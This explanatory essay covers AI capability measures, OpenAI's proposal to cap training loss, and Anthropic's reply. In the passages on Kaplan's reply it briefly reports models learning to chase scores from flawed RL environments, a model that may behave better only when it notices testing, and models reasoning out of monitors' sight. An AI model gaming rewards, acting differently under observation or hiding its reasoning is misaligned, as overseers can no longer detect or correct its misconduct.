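No single benchmark lasts long, so several groups combine many into one number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form, it assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores.

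This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 and a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one. Its capability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder. Another model that takes only the new benchmark and scores 73% is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and therefore 3 units above the old one's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic uses a version that includes its internal benchmarks.

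Pooling benchmarks dilutes the faults of any one of them, and a company that wants to raise the index has to improve on many at once. But the estimates are not very precise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 (range 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2 (range 153.7 to 159.7), and these ranges overlap too much to show which model is better. The unit also depends on the formula, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. The index therefore ranks models better than it measures the speed of progress.

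Averaging also cannot remove a bias that the benchmarks share. If most of them contain short tasks with clear answers, and companies train on such tasks, the index will rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI found a possible sign of this. Three of four capability measures began rising faster at about the time companies started using much more RL, but the fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not. WeirdML allows five attempts at submitting working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have focused on such conditions. One benchmark is thin evidence, and WeirdML may have stayed on a steady trend for another reason. Still, when companies have reason to train for the tests in an index, tests they have no reason to train for are a sensible check on it.

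### Famous theorems as a benchmark

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid several of these faults. They have no known solutions to leak, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. AI companies have used such problems to show what their models can do.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, signed a statement in September 2026 called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objected to AI companies racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solved problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race harms mathematics.

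Counting solved problems was a good proxy for progress in mathematics while people did the work, because a mathematician who settled a famous problem usually had to develop ideas that others could use. A machine might settle one with a correct proof from which nobody learns much. The medallists' objection is to using solved problems as a measure of progress in mathematics. The proof is still a real achievement and evidence that the model is good at proving theorems.

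### Perplexity

The measure that has drawn most attention since November 2026 comes from an earlier stage of development. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss, measures how badly it does this on text that developers have kept out of its training:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e^loss.

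Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.07 and the perplexity is 2.9. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.4, the loss falls to 0.61 and the perplexity to 1.8.

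Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token of probability *p*. Storing the three tokens takes 4.6 bits with the first model and 2.6 with the second. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text. This held for the models of early 2024, before companies trained them with large amounts of RL.

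### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models and proposed that developers agree on limits tied to them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

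Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is the main argument for measuring loss, because a benchmark can only test for abilities that somebody has thought of, whereas loss has kept falling as new abilities appeared. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Under the proposal, they would commit to not crossing a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

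Pachocki lists several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, a loss does not correspond to any task, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases capability without reducing loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, since part of any text is unpredictable, so a limit at 0.70 could be close to the minimum or far above it. If the minimum were 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. If the minimum were 0.2, the same two steps would remove 10% and 14%.

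Differences between companies are partly fixable. Suppose one model splits a 12-byte phrase into three tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, and another splits it into four tokens with a loss of 0.75 each. The second has a lower loss per token, but both predict the phrase equally well, with a total loss of 3.0, or 0.25 per byte. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting the loss per byte for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Suleyman's result for one of Microsoft's own models, 0.819 on OpenAI's test data with the same way of splitting text, which puts it near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from different companies can therefore be compared if the companies share their test data.

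Mowshowitz welcomes the measure but doubts that it is complete. OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though few users would call the two models similar. Falling loss may also correlate with better mathematics partly because everything about the models was improving at once. Google DeepMind researchers added, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low score does not prove accuracy.

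METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with a plausible range of four to ten times. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, METR also found that Epoch AI's index had not sped up to the same extent. A given fall in loss therefore went with a smaller rise in the index than before, so nobody can convert a limit on loss into a limit on capability at a fixed rate. This does not prove that pretraining now matters less, because much of the earlier rise in the index came from RL and reasoning, which loss does not measure.

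### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's own losses and argued against using them as the main limit. 机器之心 reports the figures that Kaplan compared, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

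A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 (on different data, so not comparable with OpenAI's), while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Loss and index score can rank even recent models differently. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index score.

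Over longer periods the two measures do move together. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 in June to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, while the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent tool for research and forecasting, and the disagreement is about what happens when developers have to stay above a threshold.

Kaplan, who cites Goodhart's law, describes several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the final product. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. All of these could happen in good faith, and they cost the developer almost nothing because customers do not pay for low loss. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell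 a worse product or lie about the results, which an auditor can detect.

In most of the earlier cases, someone wanted a proxy to look better than the truth. A company subject to a limit has the opposite incentive. Some familiar faults are also less worrying under a limit, since a model that had memorised the test data would appear closer to the limit than it really was.

Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists misbehaviour scores (lower is better) from Anthropic's automated audits of four models: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary.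 The main difficulty is that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during tests.

A serious counterargument is that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and developers rely heavily on reading that reasoning to catch misconduct. Kaplan concedes the point but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Four audit scores from one company are not enough evidence to determine which danger is greater.

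### A regularity about to be used for control

Goodhart wrote in 1975 about an observed regularity that collapses under pressure "for control purposes", and loss fits that description more closely than any benchmark does. Developers have observed for years that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, but only while every company was trying to reduce its loss and none had a reason to raise it. A binding limit on loss would change those conditions, much as the 1971 reform changed the conditions under which the Bank of England had estimated its equation for money.

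Goodhart expected most of the lending to flow through other channels when the corset restrained banks' deposits, and Kaplan similarly expects capability to come through RL if a limit restrains pretraining. Developers could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where a measurement of the pretrained model would miss it.

The link between training compute and capability has already weakened since governments began relying on it. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ computing operations in training as a threshold for strict safety duties, on the assumption that the most capable models need the most computing power. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, fell below that threshold. It attributes this to better algorithms, so the link may have failed without anyone trying to avoid the law.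 Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, which would cover these models, but the law would still depend on the same weakening link.

Pachocki did not propose relying on loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Each can fail, but a developer would find it harder to distort all of them in the same direction. Both companies have also committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of their own staff. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people manipulate a measure less when manipulation is harder, and an evaluator who can inspect the training settings and rerun the measurement would make it harder.

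PYMNTS notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also leaves open what developers must achieve before they may pass a limit, and who would verify it.
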